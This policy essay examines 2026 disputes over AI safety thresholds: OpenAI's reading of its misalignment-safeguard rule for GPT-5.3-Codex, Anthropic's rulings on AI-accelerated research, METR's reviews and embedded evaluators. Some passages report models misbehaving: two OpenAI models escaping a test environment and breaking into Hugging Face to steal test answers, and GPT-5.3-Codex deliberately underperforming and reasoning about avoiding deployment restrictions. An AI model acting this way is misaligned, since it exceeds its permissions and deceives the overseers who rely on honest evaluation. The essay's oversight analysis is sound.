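OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes three tests. On professional-level hacking puzzles, the model did about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. It found and exploited 90% of a set of real flaws in web applications, compared with 87% for the predecessor. It improved most on simulated networks, where it completed 12 of 15 attack scenarios, up from eight. In one scenario, the model had to notice that a server was running a modified program, find a copy, work out how it functioned and break in. Earlier models had managed this only when testers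 gave them the memory addresses they needed.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach OpenAI's preset scores on all three tests. OpenAI considered this necessary but not sufficient for High. The simulated networks had no defenders trying to stop the attack and less clutter than real ones. In tests by the security company Irregular, the model succeeded in 86% of attempts at network attacks, up from 68% for GPT-5.2-Codex, but did slightly worse at finding and exploiting flaws (72% against 75%). It completed none of the scenarios in a harder test of multi-stage attacks. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* called High "a conservative deployment posture".

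OpenAI had no definite evidence that the model was High but could not rule it out, so it applied the safeguards. It used the same reasoning in August when it took precautions over Astra. In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, the AI blogger thezvi praised OpenAI for this caution but was otherwise very critical of the release.

### The safeguards that critics said were missing

Under the framework, a High ruling on hacking requires OpenAI to secure the model against theft and, before releasing it, to prevent outsiders from misusing it. If OpenAI uses the model internally on a large scale, it must also have safeguards against misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

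OpenAI had prepared extensively for misuse, with automated monitoring of conversations and identity checks for users who often made risky requests. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, complained that OpenAI did not appear to have the misalignment safeguards. Nolan (2026) reported the complaint and the company's reply in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

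OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex models for five months, but it reviewed the models' actions after they happened. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal use, the document in which, if the requirement applied, it would have to show that its safeguards work.

OpenAI answered that the requirement did not apply. In a note in the system card, it wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model combined High hacking ability with long-range autonomy. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough to complete something like a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability.

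### Testing the two readings

The table sets the relevant passages of the framework beside OpenAI's later note.

| Passage | Wording | Reading it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for High hacking ability | "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment" | The critics' |
| Risk described in the same row | "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model that can bypass technical controls could compromise OpenAI's ability to manage all other risks | OpenAI's |
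| Response to long-range autonomy | A misalignment report for models with "High or Critical capabilities in any of the Tracked Categories" | Unclear |
| Appendix on misalignment safeguards | "Lack of Autonomous Capability" is one of five claims that can show the risk is low enough | The critics' |
| System card note, February 2026 | Safeguards are needed when High hacking ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy | OpenAI's |

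The best argument for OpenAI's reading is that it fits the purpose of the rule. The framework describes its safeguards as specific to particular risks, and the risk that calls for misalignment safeguards involves a model with long-range autonomy. If a model can't act on its own for long, it makes some sense not to require those safeguards.

The third passage is weak evidence for either side. Taken literally, it would require a misalignment report for every model with High ability in any category, including biology, where OpenAI already treated several models as High. But it appears in a row about long-range autonomy, so OpenAI may have intended it only for models with that ability.

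The critics can point out that the requirement has no condition about autonomy, although it does have one about the scale of internal use. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

The appendix is stronger evidence against OpenAI's reading. It allows OpenAI to satisfy the requirement by showing that a model lacks autonomy. That option would be almost useless if the requirement applied only to models that already had long-range autonomy, as OpenAI contends. The more natural interpretation is that OpenAI must first accept that the requirement applies, and may then argue in a Safeguards Report that the model can't act autonomously.

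The critics therefore seem to have the better reading, though the description of the risk gives OpenAI a real argument. The choice of reading matters even if the model had no long-range autonomy, because on the critics' reading OpenAI still had to document that conclusion and defend it as part of its safeguards, while on its own reading it had nothing more to do.

### The benefit of the doubt on autonomy

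Under its reading of the rule, OpenAI still had to decide whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. The company admitted that it had no robust tests for this and had relied on stand-ins such as TerminalBench, which measures how well a model completes tasks through the command line. A spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result.

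Some of the evidence in the system card pointed the other way. OpenAI thought the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model before release and found that it was still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already ranked first in the world on tests of autonomous work.

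However, Irregular found persistent weaknesses in planning over long periods, and OpenAI's definition requires more than working on a problem for a long time. A model must be able to complete the whole attack, including deceiving people where necessary. An honest expert could have doubted that GPT-5.3-Codex met this definition.

But OpenAI treated the model as High for hacking because it could not rule out that level of ability, while treating it as lacking autonomy because it did not yet have evidence of it. thezvi objected that if a company can't rule out a dangerous ability, it should assume the model has it. The framework's appendix gives this view some support, since its example of suitable evidence is tests that "show the model cannot act autonomously".

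OpenAI needed both its narrower reading of the rule and the benefit of the doubt on autonomy to avoid the safeguards. It made both decisions itself and published its interpretation on the day it released the model. The company promised to state its meaning more explicitly in future versions of the framework. In August, it was still preparing the next version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

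### What California's SB 53 adds

The disagreement had legal consequences because of SB 53, a California law that took effect in January 2026. The law places its main duties on companies that develop the most advanced models and have annual revenue above $500 million, according to Fortune (2026). These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and they may not make misleading statements about whether they have complied. The law counts an incident as catastrophic if it causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) lists the kinds of model behaviour the law covers, including escaping the developer's control.

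Developers must also summarise their assessment of catastrophic risk when they release a model, and regularly report to California's Office of Emergency Services on the risks of internal use. According to the law firm O'Melveny, the state's Attorney General enforces these duties and can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. thezvi thought such fines were too small to justify delaying GPT-5.3-Codex by even a day. A public finding that OpenAI had broken the law might have worried the company more.

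Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation of SB 53 "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. A company can adopt the plan it wants and change it as needed, provided it follows the current version and is honest about it. Compliance can therefore depend on the meaning of a sentence the company wrote itself, as it did here.

OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. No public ruling by the Attorney General or a court appears to have followed by December 2026, though a confidential investigation remains possible. SB 53 lets the Attorney General seek a penalty after a violation, but it doesn't give a developer or its critics anyone to ask before a release what a disputed safeguard rule means.

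In May, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes the *Preparedness Framework* as including internal practices that go beyond the company's legal duties. This complicates the legal position, because OpenAI could now argue that breaking one of those extra commitments would not break the law. An enforcer would first have to decide which commitments those were.

### A second disputed definition in July

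In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting site, to steal the answers to a hacking test. They were the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, reported that the models had operated independently for days. Johnston said they clearly had the long-range autonomy that OpenAI had found missing in February, and asked where the safeguards were now.

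The incident also started an argument about whether the models had crossed the Critical threshold. Several experts thought they had, which would have required OpenAI to halt further development. Johnston agreed on a plain reading of the threshold, but acknowledged that one route to Critical requires a model to exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and that the flaws used against Hugging Face may not have included the most severe kind.

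It was clear what the models had done, but whether they had met the threshold was still open to dispute. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about this, and promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers. California's law didn't settle the question either. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the incident fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules.

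### Why a ruling on alignment is different

OpenAI linked its training pauses in August 2026 to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that Astra might be Critical. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the journalist Alex Heath another reason for slowing training. In remarks that thezvi quotes, Altman said unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI will interrupt expensive work over safety, and anyone proposing to replace internal judgment should take that into account. Insofar as the pauses were a response to misalignment, they are weaker evidence that the company will rule impartially on dangerous capabilities, because alignment concerns what a model tends to do, including when nobody has asked it to cause harm, while capability concerns what it could do if someone drew out its full ability.

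The evidence also differs, because a single successful attack can show that a model is capable of that attack, but estimating how often a model lies takes more than one example. Good behaviour in tests may also be misleading if the model behaves well in order to be released. The AI safety company Apollo Research found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on biology or chemistry questions, and in some cases reasoned about avoiding restrictions on its deployment.

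The commercial incentives also differ. Customers don't want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, so withholding a badly aligned model partly protects the product, and the developer can try to train out the deception and release an improved version. But the abilities that make a model dangerous at hacking are closely related to the ones that make it good at programming, which customers pay for, so removing a dangerous capability may also make the model less useful.

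OpenAI's framework has no alignment threshold comparable to High or Critical. The company can instead use claims about a model's alignment to help show that its safeguards are adequate. So OpenAI could slow training over misalignment without having to settle a public argument about the wording of a capability threshold.

### Giving someone the job of interpretation

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group settles doubts about whether the company's framework covers a model. But the framework doesn't appoint anyone to interpret its safeguard requirements, so that task fell to OpenAI, which would have to pay for the safeguards.

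An outside adjudicator could have handled this question more easily than most. The usual objections about expertise, secrecy and speed are weaker when the question is what a published sentence means. The adjudicator would have needed the framework, a short submission from OpenAI and perhaps another from its critics. Deciding whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy would have been much harder and would have required access to the model.

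The charter should let the developer or an outsider refer questions about wording to the adjudicator, and require the adjudicator to publish an answer with reasons before the model is released. Until the adjudicator answers, the stricter reading should apply. Courts often similarly interpret an ambiguous contract term against the party that wrote it. OpenAI could still have openly adopted its narrower rule, but only for models it had not yet begun to test.

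The main drawback is that developers might respond by promising less. thezvi made a similar complaint about SB 53, that it in effect punishes OpenAI for making good commitments and being honest about not meeting them. An adjudicator that could only interpret a developer's promises would make this problem worse, since the company would be safest with a framework that required little. The adjudicator would also need a say in what the framework must contain.

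## Anthropic's AI research threshold in 2026: an outside evaluator reviews the ruling

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is harder for an outsider to judge than OpenAI's safeguard rule, whose meaning an outsider could have settled by reading the framework. The threshold concerns how fast Anthropic's own research is going, and most of the evidence is in internal records. In 2026 Anthropic let the nonprofit METR see many of those records. METR found fault with the argument behind Anthropic's February ruling and the wording of its August ruling, and by November METR had its own estimate.

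### What the threshold requires

Anthropic's policy gives two ways to meet the threshold, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic doesn't think even its newest model is close to that. The argument in 2026 was about the other way, a test of how fast capabilities improve from model to model. It has three conditions:

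1. Anthropic observes, or expects, a year of progress to bring as much improvement as two years would at the baseline pace.
2. It is plausible that AI doing research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
3. If the trend continues, it seems likely to produce even greater acceleration.

Under the policy, Anthropic compares the current pace of progress with both the pace it would expect if AI contributed little to research and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without much help from AI. The policy also distinguishes doubling progress from doubling researchers' productivity. A researcher who can now set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run to finish.

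### February: METR accepts the conclusion but not the argument

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR reviewed that part of the report, with access to some unpublished material, and concluded that the report did not adequately support the claim.

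Some of Anthropic's evidence came from a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey revealed little about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Its argument overlooked the possibility that AI would substantially speed up AI research well before it could do all of that research itself.

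METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because more evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field. The ruling was probably correct, but Anthropic's evidence did not justify it. Someone who checked only whether Anthropic's rulings were right would not have noticed that the evidence was inadequate.

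METR expected Anthropic to amend the report, so it wrote a second review to cover the changes. It kept the first one public, explained the differences in an appendix, and recommended that people read the original. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, such as Anthropic's internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

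### August: "not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out in August, covered models up to 15 July, and used an updated threshold. The public version said AI was significantly speeding up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) repeated this for investors and added that Claude now wrote a "large majority" of the code going into Anthropic's production systems.

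*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions and shows that Anthropic was less sure in the private one. Its central estimate of the acceleration there was just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that describing this as roughly 2 would have been more informative than describing it as less than 2.

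METR was right about this. The public sentence was literally true, but it would also have been true at 1.3, and few readers would have guessed from "not yet" that the company's figure was 1.97, only 1.5% below the threshold of 2. No measure of research progress is precise enough to tell 1.97 from 2. PURSUIT's result was also close to the threshold for significance, but PURSUIT reported its P value of 0.042, so readers could see how close.

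METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". According to Zinner, METR added that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then.

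Someone who puts the probability of a crossing at, say, 35% can consistently hold both views. METR was therefore objecting more to how firm the August 2026 ruling sounded than to its conclusion. The ruling stayed negative despite the doubt. Similar doubt would have mattered a great deal under the burden of proof that Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4 in 2025, when being unable to show that a model was below a threshold was enough to trigger stricter safeguards.

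METR's review appeared on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date the report covered. Anthropic apparently did not have to allow it. Its rules require an outside review only after a positive ruling. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested one but had not, as Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR saw the private version of the report because it was already working on a larger project at the company.

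### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

That project was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which METR published on the same day as the review. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They studied Anthropic's internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, and held about 15 interviews.

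The data included scores for models that Anthropic had not released, and the dates when most employees could first use them. Those dates matter because a model can help build its successor long before the public hears of it. METR did not try the unreleased models itself or ask to. Anthropic could decline individual requests for data, though Brinsa reports that METR got more access than it expected.

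Midway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety work. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this. METR disclosed the change, so readers know what is missing, but a sponsor that can cancel part of a review partway through has considerable control over it. RECORD's critics worried about a subtler form of this control, in which the sponsor chose what went into the files.

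METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens for using its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict checked this person's work. METR states on its website that several large developers have also given it access and tokens for its research and engineering.

Under the strict definition that clinical researchers agreed on in 2022, the tokens and the job offer might both count as conflicts of interest. METR's dependence on access to companies is probably a bigger conflict, because it would have little to evaluate if companies stopped inviting it. METR published its criticism of the redactions even though it acknowledged that such criticism could affect its future access.

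For the 11-week assessment, METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, and Anthropic could remove only non-public information. These were early terms for an embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside a developer with access close to that of its staff. Anthropic had more control over the text of METR's other work for the company that autumn. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, which appeared in Anthropic's system card. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto publication, though Anthropic removed nothing from it.

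### How solid is the estimate of 1.9?

METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index designed by the research group Epoch AI. The index combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. METR divided the rate at which scores had risen since October 2025 by the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. A ratio of 2 would mean that scores were rising twice as fast as before.

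| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment, using all its evidence | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

The confidence interval makes the main estimate look firmer than it is, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate also depends on which models are included in the trend and on how the difficulty of test questions is assumed to be distributed. Under different assumptions about difficulty, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

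The figure dropped to 1.4 when METR added other developers' models, and METR offered two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier models may have been more capable than their scores showed, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is an artefact. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

Including unreleased models had the opposite effect, raising the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discussed this in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). With only the public models, one could argue that one model had jumped ahead and the underlying pace had not changed. The newer internal models made that much less plausible.

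Even a perfectly measured ratio of 1.9 would not settle whether Anthropic had met its threshold, because METR's baseline differs from the policy's. METR compared the recent pace with the trend over a fixed 19-month period. The policy also requires a comparison with the fastest extended progress before AI contributed much. Suppose scores rose by 10 points a year in METR's baseline period and by 19 points in the latest year, a ratio of 1.9. If Anthropic had once sustained 12 points a year without AI's help, that comparison would give a ratio of only about 1.6. The difference could matter here because METR itself noted that progress at Anthropic may have been unusually slow before late 2025.

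The index also covers only well-specified tasks with gradable results, and Anthropic's models were nearing the maximum score on many of the index's benchmarks. News reports tended to omit these limitations. AP (2026), for example, wrote that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year before.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

The policy's second condition concerns the cause of the acceleration. METR guessed that AI had caused about 80% of it by October 2026 but was very unsure of the figure. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed substantially in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no consensus, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

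Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objected that METR's 80% gave AI too much credit. Apart from the computing power that goes into training a finished model, researchers need some to test their ideas. Tadepalli borrowed a simple formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Under this formula, doubling research labour alone speeds up progress by a factor of only 2^0.55, or about 1.46. To double the pace of progress, a company would have to double its research compute as well. A company whose researchers can test far more ideas has a strong incentive to add compute. Tadepalli calculated that counting the extra compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

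This would probably not change the ruling, because the policy's test is only whether AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and 40% could be substantial. But an adjudicator would have to decide whether to credit AI for compute that Anthropic added because AI had made its researchers faster.

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), published the day after METR's report, she read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had "already" crossed the threshold. She reduced the test to two conditions: progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and a plausible case that AI was the cause.

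Cotra also estimated how much AI must be helping each researcher. If the growth in training compute has not sped up, software improvements must be arriving perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. In a model where labour and research compute matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that, or about four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she raised her estimate to about ten times. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff had said that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. Cotra found the match surprisingly good, while METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

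Cotra's calculation assumes that research compute keeps growing at its old rate, which Tadepalli disputes. In her model, tripling the pace of software improvement takes nine times the labour if research compute doesn't speed up, but only three times if research compute triples too. The calculation's good match with the Slack polls could therefore be a coincidence.

But her reading of the threshold doesn't depend on that calculation, and "plausibly" is a low standard for establishing the cause. The third condition also looks likely to be met. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress accelerating further over the next year. Her case is weakest on the baseline, because METR did not publish a ratio against the fastest earlier period. Her view is compatible with most researchers' view of the July models because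 she was judging the evidence up to October.

### The evidence that Anthropic removed

METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redacted evidence included intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms were improving, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models. METR had a right to disclose the redactions and to say where its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

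This leaves readers with a good deal of evidence on the first condition, the pace of progress, but very little on the other two. Most of METR's reasons for thinking AI was the main cause are missing, and readers would need information about bottlenecks and forecasts to judge whether the acceleration will continue.

According to METR, Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the details were confidential and might help competitors speed up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post on X that Brinsa quotes from AP's report. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

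That is a serious reason, because publishing instructions for faster AI research could make people less safe if such research is dangerous. But the same redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its rivals, and outsiders can't tell which purpose a particular redaction serves. McCandlish, who defends the redactions, also helped make the ruling that the removed evidence would have let others check. As Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, McCandlish is one of the two people who decide whether the company's risk assessments are adequate.

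METR didn't endorse Anthropic's reasoning, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Competent people disagree about ambiguous evidence, which is a good argument for a second reader. PURSUIT gave each dossier to two physicians for this reason, but only one outside team is known to have read Anthropic's evidence.

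Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get any report at all. He also backed a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version. A less drastic solution would be for Anthropic to show the unredacted evidence to another evaluator under a duty of confidentiality, which its rules for outside reviews already allow.

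### Three securities filings and a system card

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and it made its positive ruling in the prospectus, which had to describe risks to the business. Zinner compared successive versions of the prospectus.

In the first version, dated 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until after it had happened. In the 2 November version, the company added that this had already occurred, and also said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

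On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had determined that it had met the threshold. The company based this on its overall pace of progress and on how it expected future models to perform, not on its observations of current ones. It also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. It was still assessing the data and working out the implications, and promised further reports.

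A day earlier, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had said Anthropic did not think that model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner found no separate announcement of the new ruling in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

No public evidence shows that METR's assessment changed Anthropic's mind, although METR published it between the second filing and the third. Anthropic was already warning on 2 November that it might soon meet the threshold, and the reason it gave on 10 November was its own expectations. Anthropic had also reviewed METR's draft for redactions before publication, so the dates alone don't show who influenced whom.

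The prospectus may have influenced the wording, though. A company can be liable to investors for misleading statements in a prospectus, and Anthropic's admission that it had missed an earlier acceleration is franker than anything in the public text of the August ruling. If legal liability did make Anthropic franker, that is a reason to attach some to safety reports.

### Why the documents gave different answers

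The system card and the 10 November filing can both be correct, because they answer different questions. So do several of the earlier findings.

| Question | Source | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Could one model replace all of Anthropic's research staff? | Mythos 5.2 system card, 9 November | It does not seem close |
| Has Mythos 5.2 met the threshold? | Mythos 5.2 system card, 9 November | No, but uncertain |
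| Had progress doubled by 15 July? | Anthropic's public report, August | Not yet |
| Had progress doubled by 15 July? | METR's review, 5 November | Plausibly, but most researchers leaned towards no |
| How fast was progress by October? | METR's assessment, 5 November | About twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, on well-specified tasks |
| Has Anthropic met the threshold, counting what it expects? | Securities filing, 10 November | Yes |

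Suppose a company's baseline is 10 points of progress a year and the threshold is 20. It gained 19 points in the past year and expects to gain 24 in the next. The company has crossed the threshold if the rule covers expected progress, but not if it covers only observed progress, so evaluators who agree on the data could still reach different rulings.

Asking whether one model has met a pace test is even odder, because measuring pace requires comparing the scores of several models over time. The newest model could be unremarkable even though the pace of progress has doubled, or it could be a large jump that later models don't sustain.

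There are good reasons to include expectations. Anthropic concedes in its filing that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators". By the time a model's test scores show faster progress, the research behind that model is finished and its successor may already be in training. A threshold that required an observed doubling would often trigger safeguards too late.

But expectations are also harder to check. METR could examine existing test scores, whereas the November ruling depends on forecasts, and Anthropic's redactions included forecasts. The filing does not specify which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. Because the company ruled against itself, there is little reason to suspect that it chose a convenient forecast. A forecast of slower progress would suit the company much better and would be just as hard for outsiders to check.

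The positive ruling also had milder consequences for Anthropic than a Critical ruling would have for OpenAI, which would have to halt further development. Zinner mentions no such halt in describing Anthropic's plans. The company intends to record all critical AI development activity, which it calls an "eyes on everything" state, and to use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and more systematic tests of its models' alignment.

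It isn't clear whether the ruling triggers a compulsory outside review. A review is required only if Anthropic concludes that a particular model is past the threshold. In November Anthropic ruled on its overall progress while maintaining that its newest model had not met the threshold. It could argue that no model is past the threshold, so no review is due. But a review would better serve the rule's purpose, because heavily redacted forecasts are the kind of evidence that most needs an outside reader.

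An adjudicator's charter could prevent some of this confusion by requiring separate rulings on observed and expected progress, each with a number, a range and the date it covers. Each forecast would go into the dossier when the company made it, so the adjudicator could later compare it with the outcome and judge how far to trust the next one.

### A common measure for all developers

In July, before any of this became known, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) proposed a common minimum threshold for all developers, measured by a shared method, in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. Companies could still set stricter thresholds of their own. They pointed out that companies define their thresholds differently and often rely on private tests, so outsiders can't verify a ruling or compare one company's with another's.

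For hacking and biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues would base the threshold on expected harm, which is the number of likely attacks multiplied by the chance of success and the damage from each success. That doesn't work for automated research, which could make many dangers worse without leading to any particular one, so they use the observed rate of AI progress instead. An auditor would choose a measure of progress, establish a baseline trend, and determine whether a new model breaks it. Anterola and colleagues think this method would cover the thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

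A shared method would have helped with the argument over the 1.97 estimate. If someone other than Anthropic had fixed the index, the baseline period and the treatment of unreleased models beforehand, neither Anthropic nor its critics could have chosen among them after seeing the results. In METR's alternative analyses, reasonable choices gave estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9. The auditor would still need the scores and dates of internal models, because leaving them out lowers the estimate.

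The proposal also avoids the dispute between METR and Tadepalli, since its three steps don't include working out how much of the acceleration AI caused. But this means a company could cross the threshold simply by buying far more computing power. That may be acceptable for a minimum standard, because very fast progress leaves less time to prepare safeguards, whatever its cause.

The test's main weakness is that it relies on observed progress. By that measure, Anthropic might still have been just under the threshold in November, when the company had already concluded from its own forecasts that it had crossed it.

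## Evaluators placed inside AI companies: the commitments of September 2026

METR was able to challenge Anthropic's rulings on automated research because Anthropic had shown it internal records. In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies proposed to make such access routine by letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. This would give outsiders much more of the evidence they need to judge whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, but the companies would still make the ruling.

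### What the chief executives promised

The proposal came from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies should slow down enough for safety work to keep up, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face that summer.

Amodei proposed, as a first step, that every leading company give a team of embedded evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and of the training that produced them. Amodei committed Anthropic to doing this whatever its competitors did, and asked governments to require the competitors to do the same.

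Sam Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). An open letter published six days later, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), links to similar calls by Elon Musk of SpaceX, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release, according to Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026). Hassabis had suggested such a body in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the self-regulatory body for American stockbrokers.

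In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asked whether the industry should police itself at all. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI had done by December

Anthropic's first agreement was with the consulting firm Accenture, which will test its models, their alignment and their safeguards. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying Accenture, though it acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better.

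On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR employee-like access. Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto METR's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, as an evaluator and mentions early talks with several others, including Hugging Face.

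OpenAI first published principles for outside assessors. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before an assessor makes them public, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). On 16 November, OpenAI named its first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They get some of the resources that its own researchers use, such as source code, training data and saved versions of models, depending on what each assessment needs.

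The fullest published terms are in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave.

| Evaluator and company | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments | Anthropic can redact non-public information |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Models, alignment and safeguards | Anthropic pays for the work |
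| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developer | Six people for four months, with access limited to the task |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's alignment tests work | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models |
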